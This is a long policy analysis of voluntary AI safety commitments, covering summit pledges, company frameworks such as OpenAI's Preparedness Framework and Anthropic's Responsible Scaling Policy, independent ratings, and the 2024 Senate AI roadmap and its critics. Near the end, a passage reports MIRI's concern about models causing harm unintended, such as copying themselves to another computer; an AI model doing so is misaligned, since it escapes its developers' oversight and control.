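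Measuring the commitments' effect would require records of what companies did before they signed, or a comparison with similar companies that did not sign. Economists studying the chemical industry had both because of a government register of emissions, but Wang and colleagues had neither. MIT Technology Review had the same problem in an earlier check. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the magazine found more red-teaming and watermarking but could not tell how much of this was due to the commitments.

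The scores describe 2024 and are a poor guide to how the same companies behave in 2026. They cover models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much more capable systems have since replaced. Ratings of company safety policies can't be used to update the scores, because those policies contain different promises from the White House commitments.

### Writing promises that outsiders can check

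Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company or its role in the industry, so that a business that doesn't develop models isn't promising to guard model weights. The White House had already started doing this in its 2024 commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match their different platforms. Finally, they want companies to publish evidence of what they have done, for example in a report six months after signing.

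Regular reports would solve much of the problem of companies not disclosing what they have done, but companies would still be assessing themselves. Salesforce's *Voluntary AI Commitments* announces "significant progress" on the promises, but the researchers gave the company 15 points out of 30. They gave it no credit for its bug bounty because Salesforce had never said that the programme covered its AI systems. An independent auditor could ask to see the programme's rules, and the White House accord of September 2026 at least provides for auditors.

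A company can also change its own record. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched its commitments to its actions. In early 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Removing the commitments from a website doesn't break them, and under the original text they were to last until regulation arrived, not until Biden left office. But Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, as updated in July 2026, links the company's work on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting to later international pledges and not to the White House ones. Outsiders who want to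 check whether Anthropic is still keeping its 2023 commitments therefore have to match them to its current practices themselves.

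## Summit pledges and company safety policies from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 White House commitments committed companies to testing their models but did not specify which results should stop a release. Over the next eighteen months, governments used international summits to persuade developers to put criteria for stopping a release in writing. Each company set its own criteria, and some of the most important ones have since changed.

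### The pledges at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and placed no duties on companies. A minister told the UK Parliament that, before the summit, the government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies.

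Four developers also agreed at Bletchley to let their models be tested before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the latest agreements "speak for themselves".

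At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the large American developers, Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

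This promise was more demanding than any in the White House text, but the companies would choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Their approaches could also "evolve", as long as they published the changes and their reasons. A company that weakened its policy and explained why could argue that it was still keeping the promise. According to the UK government, 27 governments separately agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Outsiders could then at least compare the companies' thresholds with the shared ones.

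### Paris, New Delhi and the demand for red lines

The companies' deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, by which time political interest in safety had faded. US Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that leaders should stop dwelling on safety and seize AI's opportunities. Fifty-seven states and international bodies signed a declaration on matters such as sustainability, human rights and the future of work, but the United States and Britain refused. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but said that the leading democracies had failed to agree on regulation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that the summit's emphasis on benefits raised questions about the future of the Seoul goals.

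At the latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, India's government announced another set of voluntary company commitments. The new commitments covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. They did not strengthen the Seoul promises on severe risks.

Shortly after the Paris summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, asked 44 civil-society organisations to rank ten measures (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025, *10 AI Governance Priorities*). A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on. Legally binding "red lines" for certain dangerous systems came first with an average of 7.25, followed by compulsory independent audits with penalties (6.52), crisis plans (5.98) and protection for whistleblowers (5.27). Holding more summits came last, with 3.16.

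Jeanmaire and colleagues overstate this result when they call it "overwhelming consensus" on legally binding measures. A score of 7.25 means an average rank between third and fourth. The ten scores total less than 49, but would total 55 if every organisation had ranked every measure, so some organisations left measures out. The organisers found respondents through civil-society networks and accept that the sample cannot represent everyone.

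The wording of the top two measures may also have helped. The red lines covered both "uncontrollable" AI and human rights, and the audits covered both bias and broken safety commitments, so safety organisations and civil-rights groups could each find their priority in them. A separate measure on sustainability, equity and labour protections ranked ninth, with a score of 3.57.

### How a company safety policy works

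A company safety policy is a set of if-then rules: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, then the company must take certain precautions. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how the rules fit together. For biological and chemical weapons, it works like this:

1. OpenAI names an ability that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Here, the ability is helping people to make such weapons.
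2. It sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.
3. It tests models during development and before release for signs that they have reached a threshold.
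4. If a model is High, OpenAI must have strong protections against theft and misuse before releasing it.
5. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

An internal group of safety leaders recommends what to do at each stage, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

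The third step has proved the hardest. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

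Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it admitted in its log of policy updates (2026) that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Subjective judgement is a problem here because the company has a stake in the answer. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then add costly safeguards or even pause.

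### One layer of defence, or a stage on the way to law

Shortly after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that company safety policies were useful as one layer of "defense in depth", in which imperfect protections back each other up, but that companies could violate them without serious repercussions and the pursuit of profit would weaken them. The Center therefore thought the safety movement should not devote most of its political energy to such policies, and that campaigning for more of them had brought diminishing returns since the White House commitments. It wanted binding law instead, and suggested starting with the companies that design, make and rent out AI chips, because AI developers can't do without them.

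A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that breaking one does a company more harm than this suggests. The company looks untrustworthy to employees and regulators. If it used the promise to sell products or attract shareholders, it may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading investors. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. The reader added that campaigners who dismiss each promise as soon as they have won it give companies little reason to make another.

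Wildeford wants companies to try safety practices before lawmakers impose them, and sees company policies as the first stage of a longer process. Governments then bring companies together to make joint pledges, such as the one in Seoul, and the practices that work become industry norms. If too few companies follow the norms, or the norms prove too weak, lawmakers can make them compulsory and add to them. Companies that backslide risk public anger and government action, but Wildeford admits that this is true only if governments and the public are paying attention.

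The two positions are closer than they look, since both end in legislation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and also advised Elon Musk's company xAI, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the Seoul commitments helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", which is nearly the same as Wildeford's argument. They disagree about how far the promises can be relied on until legislation passes, and the record since Seoul provides some evidence on that question.

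### Who published, and when

Most of the large American developers met the Paris deadline. Wildeford lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that published frameworks around the time of the summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published policies. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories. But as of March 2025, METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* included only ten of the original 16. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing.

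The Seoul pledge didn't lead to all ten policies either. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies, and OpenAI's progress report for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025) dates its framework to December 2023. The deadline probably influenced companies such as Meta and Amazon, which published close to it, but it had much less effect on those that missed it. In early 2026, Williams and Freund still put the total at twelve.

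A company can also publish a policy without following it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short initial safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

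The parliamentarians' complaint was reasonable, because a report that comes out after the public has started using a model can't inform anyone's decision about whether to use it. A breach would be hard to prove, though. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model and to be publicly transparent about how they do so, but it sets no date for publishing the results. The White House promises were difficult to check for the same reason.

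### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts in the industry.

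These conditions are real, and the public announcement would be embarrassing. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the other three, and the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If several companies each promise only to stay somewhat safer than their worst competitor, one reckless release could lower safeguards across the industry.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency". In the second version, of October 2024, a footnote extended it to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Few people seem to have noticed. Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk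 acceptable, and many readers took that as a firm promise to pause.

Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model approached one. It also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the think tank RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

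The central argument of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised that July, is that if the company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

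In an appendix, Anthropic does promise to delay some "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all the competitors near that level have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. The promise doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless rival, where the theoretical models of AI races predict the most corner-cutting. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but outsiders can't hold the company to that statement of intent.

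In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to such promises from AI companies. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would abandon under pressure. They also value the new public roadmap of safety goals and the new "Risk Reports", which explain every three to six months why Anthropic thinks its decisions to proceed are justified, including for some models that it uses only internally.

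Anthropic still writes those reports about itself. The policy requires an outside review only when a model is highly capable and the published report leaves out important information. An April 2026 revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request a review at other times. A July revision narrowed the group entitled to a completely unredacted report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

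The evidence from Anthropic supports both sides. The company credits its policy with forcing it to build better filters against biological-weapons requests, which it deployed in May 2025. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but it is a specific account of a voluntary rule changing a company's behavior, and the White House commitments have produced little evidence of that kind. But the Center for AI Safety had predicted that commercial pressure would erode these policies. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation for its rewrite of the policy. The loss of trust that the Center's reader had warned of was real but did not prevent the rewrite.

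It is also unclear how version 3 fits with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's policy now allows for the company to go ahead when the risk from AI across the industry is high, partly because its own model adds little to the total. At Seoul it had promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Anthropic can point to the sentence in the commitments that allows approaches to evolve, and it explained its reasons publicly. But if that sentence covers the promise to stop as well as the methods for keeping it, the promise placed little constraint on the company from the start.

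### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new monitoring and security measures that were affecting how fast the company developed models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

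Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework and that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

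None of this proves that OpenAI broke its policy. It declared that the threshold had been crossed, which a company that cared only about speed would have avoided, and a 20 percent overhead is substantial. But the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards, and OpenAI wrote the specification. If a regulator had been in charge, it would have had to approve the new standard before the company could rely on it. By late September OpenAI was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training runs. It called full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

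### What the independent ratings measure

Two organisations have graded the companies. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked eight outside experts to grade eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the companies' written policies against the way other dangerous industries manage risk, looking at how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The table shows the five companies that appear in both the index and SaferAI's July 2025 ratings.

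| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The other three companies in the index, all Chinese, got a D or D-minus, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. SaferAI rated no company above "weak".

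Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead and score no company well, but they differ on Google DeepMind and Meta, probably because they measure different things. SaferAI rates written policies, so a company could score well for a good policy that it ignored. The index also covers conduct, but it relies on the judgement of a few experts and tends to reward companies that disclose more. Low grades also support the Future of Life Institute's campaign for binding rules, although outside experts assign them. Both sets of scores predate Anthropic's version 3 and the Astra decision, so they are a poor guide to current policies.

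### From company policy to law

Wildeford's prediction that voluntary practice would lead to law has partly come true. Anthropic says the principles behind these policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, all of which have begun to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund agree that company policies served as a foundation for such rules. The move from voluntary practice to law took less than three years, much less time than in aviation.

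Companies now keep their legal and voluntary commitments separate. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and the voluntary one does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. This is roughly what Wildeford would expect, but it also means a company can still rewrite its voluntary commitments whenever it likes.

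Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy are a good argument for moving faster towards a rule that covers every developer. If no developer can stay careful while others are not, only such a rule will help, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic should campaign harder for one. Anthropic accepts the premise in its policy and concludes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

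## The Senate roadmap of May 2024 and the civil-society shadow report

In April 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, announced that he would lead an effort in Congress to regulate AI. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap that set a large spending target but left almost every decision about regulation to the Senate's committees. Civil-society groups published a report in response about a week later.

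### Nine closed forums

Schumer formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. After three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the group held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December, on subjects including jobs, elections and national security. More than 150 people took part. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that over 70 senators came to at least one forum.

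About half of the 31 guests at the first forum came from technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. The others included union leaders and Maya Wiley, who runs the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The eighth forum, on long-term risks, included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two AI researchers who warn of catastrophe, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

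The public could not attend any of the forums. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked". The working group later published the guests' names, links to their written statements and a one-paragraph summary of each forum. The summaries attribute views to "some participants" or "many participants", so outsiders can't tell from them whose arguments shaped the final text.

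### What the senators proposed

The roadmap came out on 15 May 2024 under the title *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its most definite recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", with emergency funding until the normal budget caught up. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel from industry and academia that, as FedScoop reports, issued its conclusions in 2021. The money would go to research, chips, shared computing for academics and the government's new AI Safety Institute. The roadmap contains no figure for defence, though Schumer said that defence could receive a similar amount, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*.

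The senators cited six pending bills by number. They supported three that would fund research computing and prize competitions, one that would let small businesses spend government-backed loans on AI software, and one that would track how automation affects jobs. They endorsed only the section of the sixth that ordered a review of gaps in financial regulation. None of these provisions would have required a developer to test a model before release.

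The roadmap never uses the word "extinction", but it does mention catastrophic risks, so Roll Call's report that it "made no mention of extinction risks" was misleading. The introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", and the summary of the eighth forum records wide disagreement about "catastrophic and existential risks". The senators also accepted that AI could make bioweapons more dangerous, and asked committees to consider the advice of two expert commissions on the subject. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop "an appropriate policy framework". Their most drastic idea was that some AI systems might be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify them, much as it does nuclear weapons information, and they asked committees to work out when that would apply.

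The working group encouraged companies to evaluate their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". Compliance would be voluntary, and the industry would set the standards itself. Companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit later that month. Committees were to develop a framework specifying when compulsory testing would be warranted.

On liability, the senators asked committees to "consider whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards to hold developers, the businesses that use their models, and end users accountable for harm. They took no position on negligence or strict liability.

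Some of the roadmap's requests were firmer. The senators supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and asked committees to develop legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They were willing to take a position on regulation where they agreed, but evidently had not agreed on what to require of developers of the most capable models.

### The shadow report

EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates put their names to *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. Thirteen groups wrote it and the rest signed it, although the list appears to include one Georgetown research centre twice. The report calls it "futile" to analyse the roadmap in depth and instead sets out eleven areas for legislation, with links to 206 sources, some published years before the forums. If so much evidence of harm existed in 2023, the Senate did not need another year to collect it. Fortune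 (2024) reports that Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, one of the thirteen groups, called the forums "a stalling tactic".

Friends of the Earth and its co-authors blame the technology industry for the delay. They report that 41 percent of forum participants had ties to the industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023, and Schumer had taken more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the sector. They also note that in 2022 he declined to bring antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies to a vote. According to Roll Call, the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 to 460 in one year.

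These figures show that companies had access and used it, but not what they got in return. The $64 million covers everything the four companies lobbied about, and the 460 organisations include AARP, which represents older Americans. The shadow report treats the industry's praise for the roadmap as a sign of capture, but companies would also have been pleased if four senators from two parties had failed to agree on any new duties. The process makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. Public hearings would have left a record of what companies asked for, which critics could have compared with the final text.

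The shadow report is wrong to say that the forum on "high impact" uses of AI included no critics of law-enforcement technology. Surya Mattu attended, and he co-wrote "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation of software that courts used to predict future crimes. The report itself cites that investigation as evidence. It has a better case when it says that the senators heard such critics and then did little with what they said.

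They also object to spending $32 billion a year "without a vision for how this innovation will serve the public". The amount may have been less controversial than this suggests, since according to the working group, everyone at the forum on innovation agreed that the government should invest at least that much each year from 2026. The guests included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, former White House advisers who had helped write the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Both later attacked the roadmap, which Nelson called "too flimsy to protect our values".

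In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), Venkatasubramanian says that participant after participant had asked for research into how AI affects people and institutions, but that the senators chose to spend the money on narrow technical projects and "deep giveaways for defense". Kak and West feared that public money would strengthen the companies that already own the data centres. The roadmap does include research on privacy and transparency, and computing for academics in all 50 states, but it attaches no conditions that would stop the largest companies from collecting much of the rest of the money.

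The shadow report's third objection concerns harms that researchers have already documented. It describes a 25-year-old Detroit man whom police arrested for theft after facial recognition software misidentified him, and mortgage software that denied Black and Hispanic borrowers fair rates. The senators wrote that existing civil-rights laws needed to apply to AI "consistently and effectively", and asked committees to consider finding and closing any gaps. They were more guarded about the harm itself, acknowledging that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraging committees to explore how AI may affect some groups differently. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Miller and Hendrix that this was inadequate after numerous organisations had presented evidence at the forums. He cited tenant-screening software that attaches criminal or eviction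 records to people with similar names. EPIC's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) called the Senate document a roadmap for developing AI and "not a meaningful roadmap to actually regulate AI".

The shadow report overstates some of the roadmap's omissions. It says the effects of AI on the environment were "entirely left out", but the senators asked committees to address AI's rising energy demand and wanted the government to survey data centres' energy use. But they treated energy mainly as a matter of cost and competition with China, and the roadmap contains nothing about the market power of the largest companies.

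For AI that affects people's rights or their access to services, the shadow report calls for vendors and public authorities to show why a system is beneficial before anyone uses it, and for the people affected to be able to reject it. It also raises concerns about audits, because even a formally independent auditor can come to depend on its reputation with the industry and soften its findings. The chemical industry's experience with outside certification suggests this concern is justified.

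### What the safety organisations wanted

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk were less hostile, and some were pleased. Eric Gastfriend, who then ran Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the roadmap's coverage of current harms, national security and emerging threats "an impressive achievement" (Gastfriend, 2024, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*). His group had campaigned for some of the same measures, including more money for government work on AI standards. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, also applauded the senators for the Future of Life Institute and was glad they recognised the risks of AGI, but he wanted regulation urgently.

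The harshest reaction came from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that worked on catastrophic risk. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination", because a year of listening had produced no draft legislation. The Center had already published a model bill that would create a government office to collect information about dangerous AI abilities and prepare to intervene.

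The senators had already recognized catastrophic risk, and these groups wanted someone to have the power to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) makes the most detailed case. It accepts the roadmap's idea of regulating most AI systems by use, since a financial regulator can oversee software built only for finance. But if schools, hospitals and the armed forces all use one general-purpose model, no existing regulator is clearly responsible for it. The Institute therefore repeated its 2023 open letter's call for federal licensing, with independent checks and the burden of proof on developers.

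A model would come under these rules if it passed any one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ computing operations in training, 100 billion parameters, or a certain score on a test of its abilities, so a developer could not avoid the rules by keeping just one measure low. Developers of the most advanced models would face strict liability. For somewhat less capable models, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved otherwise.

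The shadow report would support the burden of proof in this scheme, but a model could pass every test for weapons and loss of control and still help a landlord discriminate. The two groups of critics also judge the roadmap differently. A safety organisation could reasonably call it a first step, because the senators had taken up a subject that few legislators discussed. Civil-rights groups already had decades of anti-discrimination law and evidence to draw on, so they saw little progress in a roadmap that said those laws apply to AI and asked committees to look for gaps.

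### Two earlier Senate frameworks

The working group could have borrowed from two frameworks by other senators. Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley had published one in September 2023, which Blumenthal hoped to turn into a bill by the end of that year. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the working group another. Both were outlines rather than bills, but they were far more specific than the roadmap about what developers would have to do.

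| | Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Romney and colleagues, April 2024 | Roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Committees to consider rules based on a system's abilities |
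| Before release | A licence, conditional on testing and risk management | Notice before training, then an evaluation and a licence | Committees to decide when testing should be compulsory |
| Oversight | A new independent body with power to audit | A new agency, an existing one or a joint body | No overseer named |
| Liability | Penalties from the overseer and lawsuits by victims | Not addressed | Committees to consider whether new standards are needed |

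AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the Blumenthal and Hawley text, which includes measures that suit both groups of critics. It would require licences for the most capable models, as safety organisations wanted, and let people sue when AI violated their civil rights or privacy. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. People would have a right to human review of important decisions about them, and the oversight body's staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules.

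Some companies liked Hawley and Blumenthal's framework. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling it "a strong and positive step". At least one of the largest developers had therefore publicly endorsed a plan for licensing, which complicates the charge that industry kept binding rules out of the roadmap. But praising an outline commits a company to very little, and a licence that Microsoft can easily afford may keep out smaller rivals.

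The letter from Romney and his colleagues (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) focused more narrowly on the risk that terrorists or hostile states could use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Under their proposal, companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would notify the overseer before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against its use for any of these weapons, and protect the model from theft. The overseer would then decide how widely the developer could share the model. It could license a low-risk model for anyone to download and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

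The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred trillion trillion calculations. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, the rules would cover only models that nobody had yet developed. Blumenthal and Hawley, by contrast, named GPT-4, which was already on the market.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, called the Romney framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with people misusing AI (MIRI, 2024). It left out models that cause harm when nobody intends it, for example by copying themselves to another computer. Such a model could be dangerous while its developer was still training it, so a check before release would come too late. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations during development as well, and compulsory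 external audits.

It also predicted that the threshold would become outdated. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years later developers could match a 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would fall outside the rules.

The working group left out the licences, the overseer, the notice before training and the victims' right to sue. The roadmap doesn't mention either framework, and it came out two days before Romney's deadline for public comments on his. The ideas survived in later proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced an AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Senators proposed mandatory rules again in autumn 2026.

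### The roadmap's defenders

Many business groups welcomed the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and said many matched what the Chamber had long wanted. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, praised the focus on innovation and the call for a privacy law. Todd O'Boyle of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress was glad to find no "scaremongering" and no "one-size-fits-all federal agency". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation thought Congress had learned from Europe, where in her view strict rules had come before investment. She accepted that some problems might need new regulation but thought guidelines and incentives could deal with many others.

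*Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the roadmap much as the shadow report does, as a wish list with no new constraints on companies. But Reason considered the missing rules the best thing about it, and concluded that "it could have been a lot worse". The magazine favours "permission-less innovation", in which companies can release products without first asking the government. It also disliked the $32 billion, noting a Goldman Sachs projection that private spending on AI could reach $200 billion by 2025. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought the senators had already gone too far. He objected to new export controls and to treating AI models like nuclear secrets, which he considered a response to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

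Permissionless innovation works well when a bad product does limited damage and its maker can withdraw it. Much software meets these conditions, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon does not, and by late 2026 it was no longer fair to call the risks from advanced AI "unempirical". The argument is also little comfort to someone who has already lost a home or a job because of a faulty product, unless the courts can provide a remedy, and the senators had left open whether they could.

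Schumer said that innovation had to be "our north star", but he did not claim that the absence of rules was a merit. The goal included "sustainable innovation", by which he meant finding ways to limit bias, job losses and other damage. He argued that AI was too new and changing too fast for Congress to be confident about the answers, and that only a bipartisan compromise could pass. He wanted the roadmap to "supplement, not supplant" the work of the committees. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) report in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* that he had ruled out waiting for "one huge comprehensive plan", so that committees could pass bills as they became ready. On the day of the release, one committee was already working on three bills about AI in elections.

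Some critics accepted part of this defence. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, hoped the forums had left senators better informed and less likely to make mistakes. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had briefed the working group, told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year when voters cared most about inflation.

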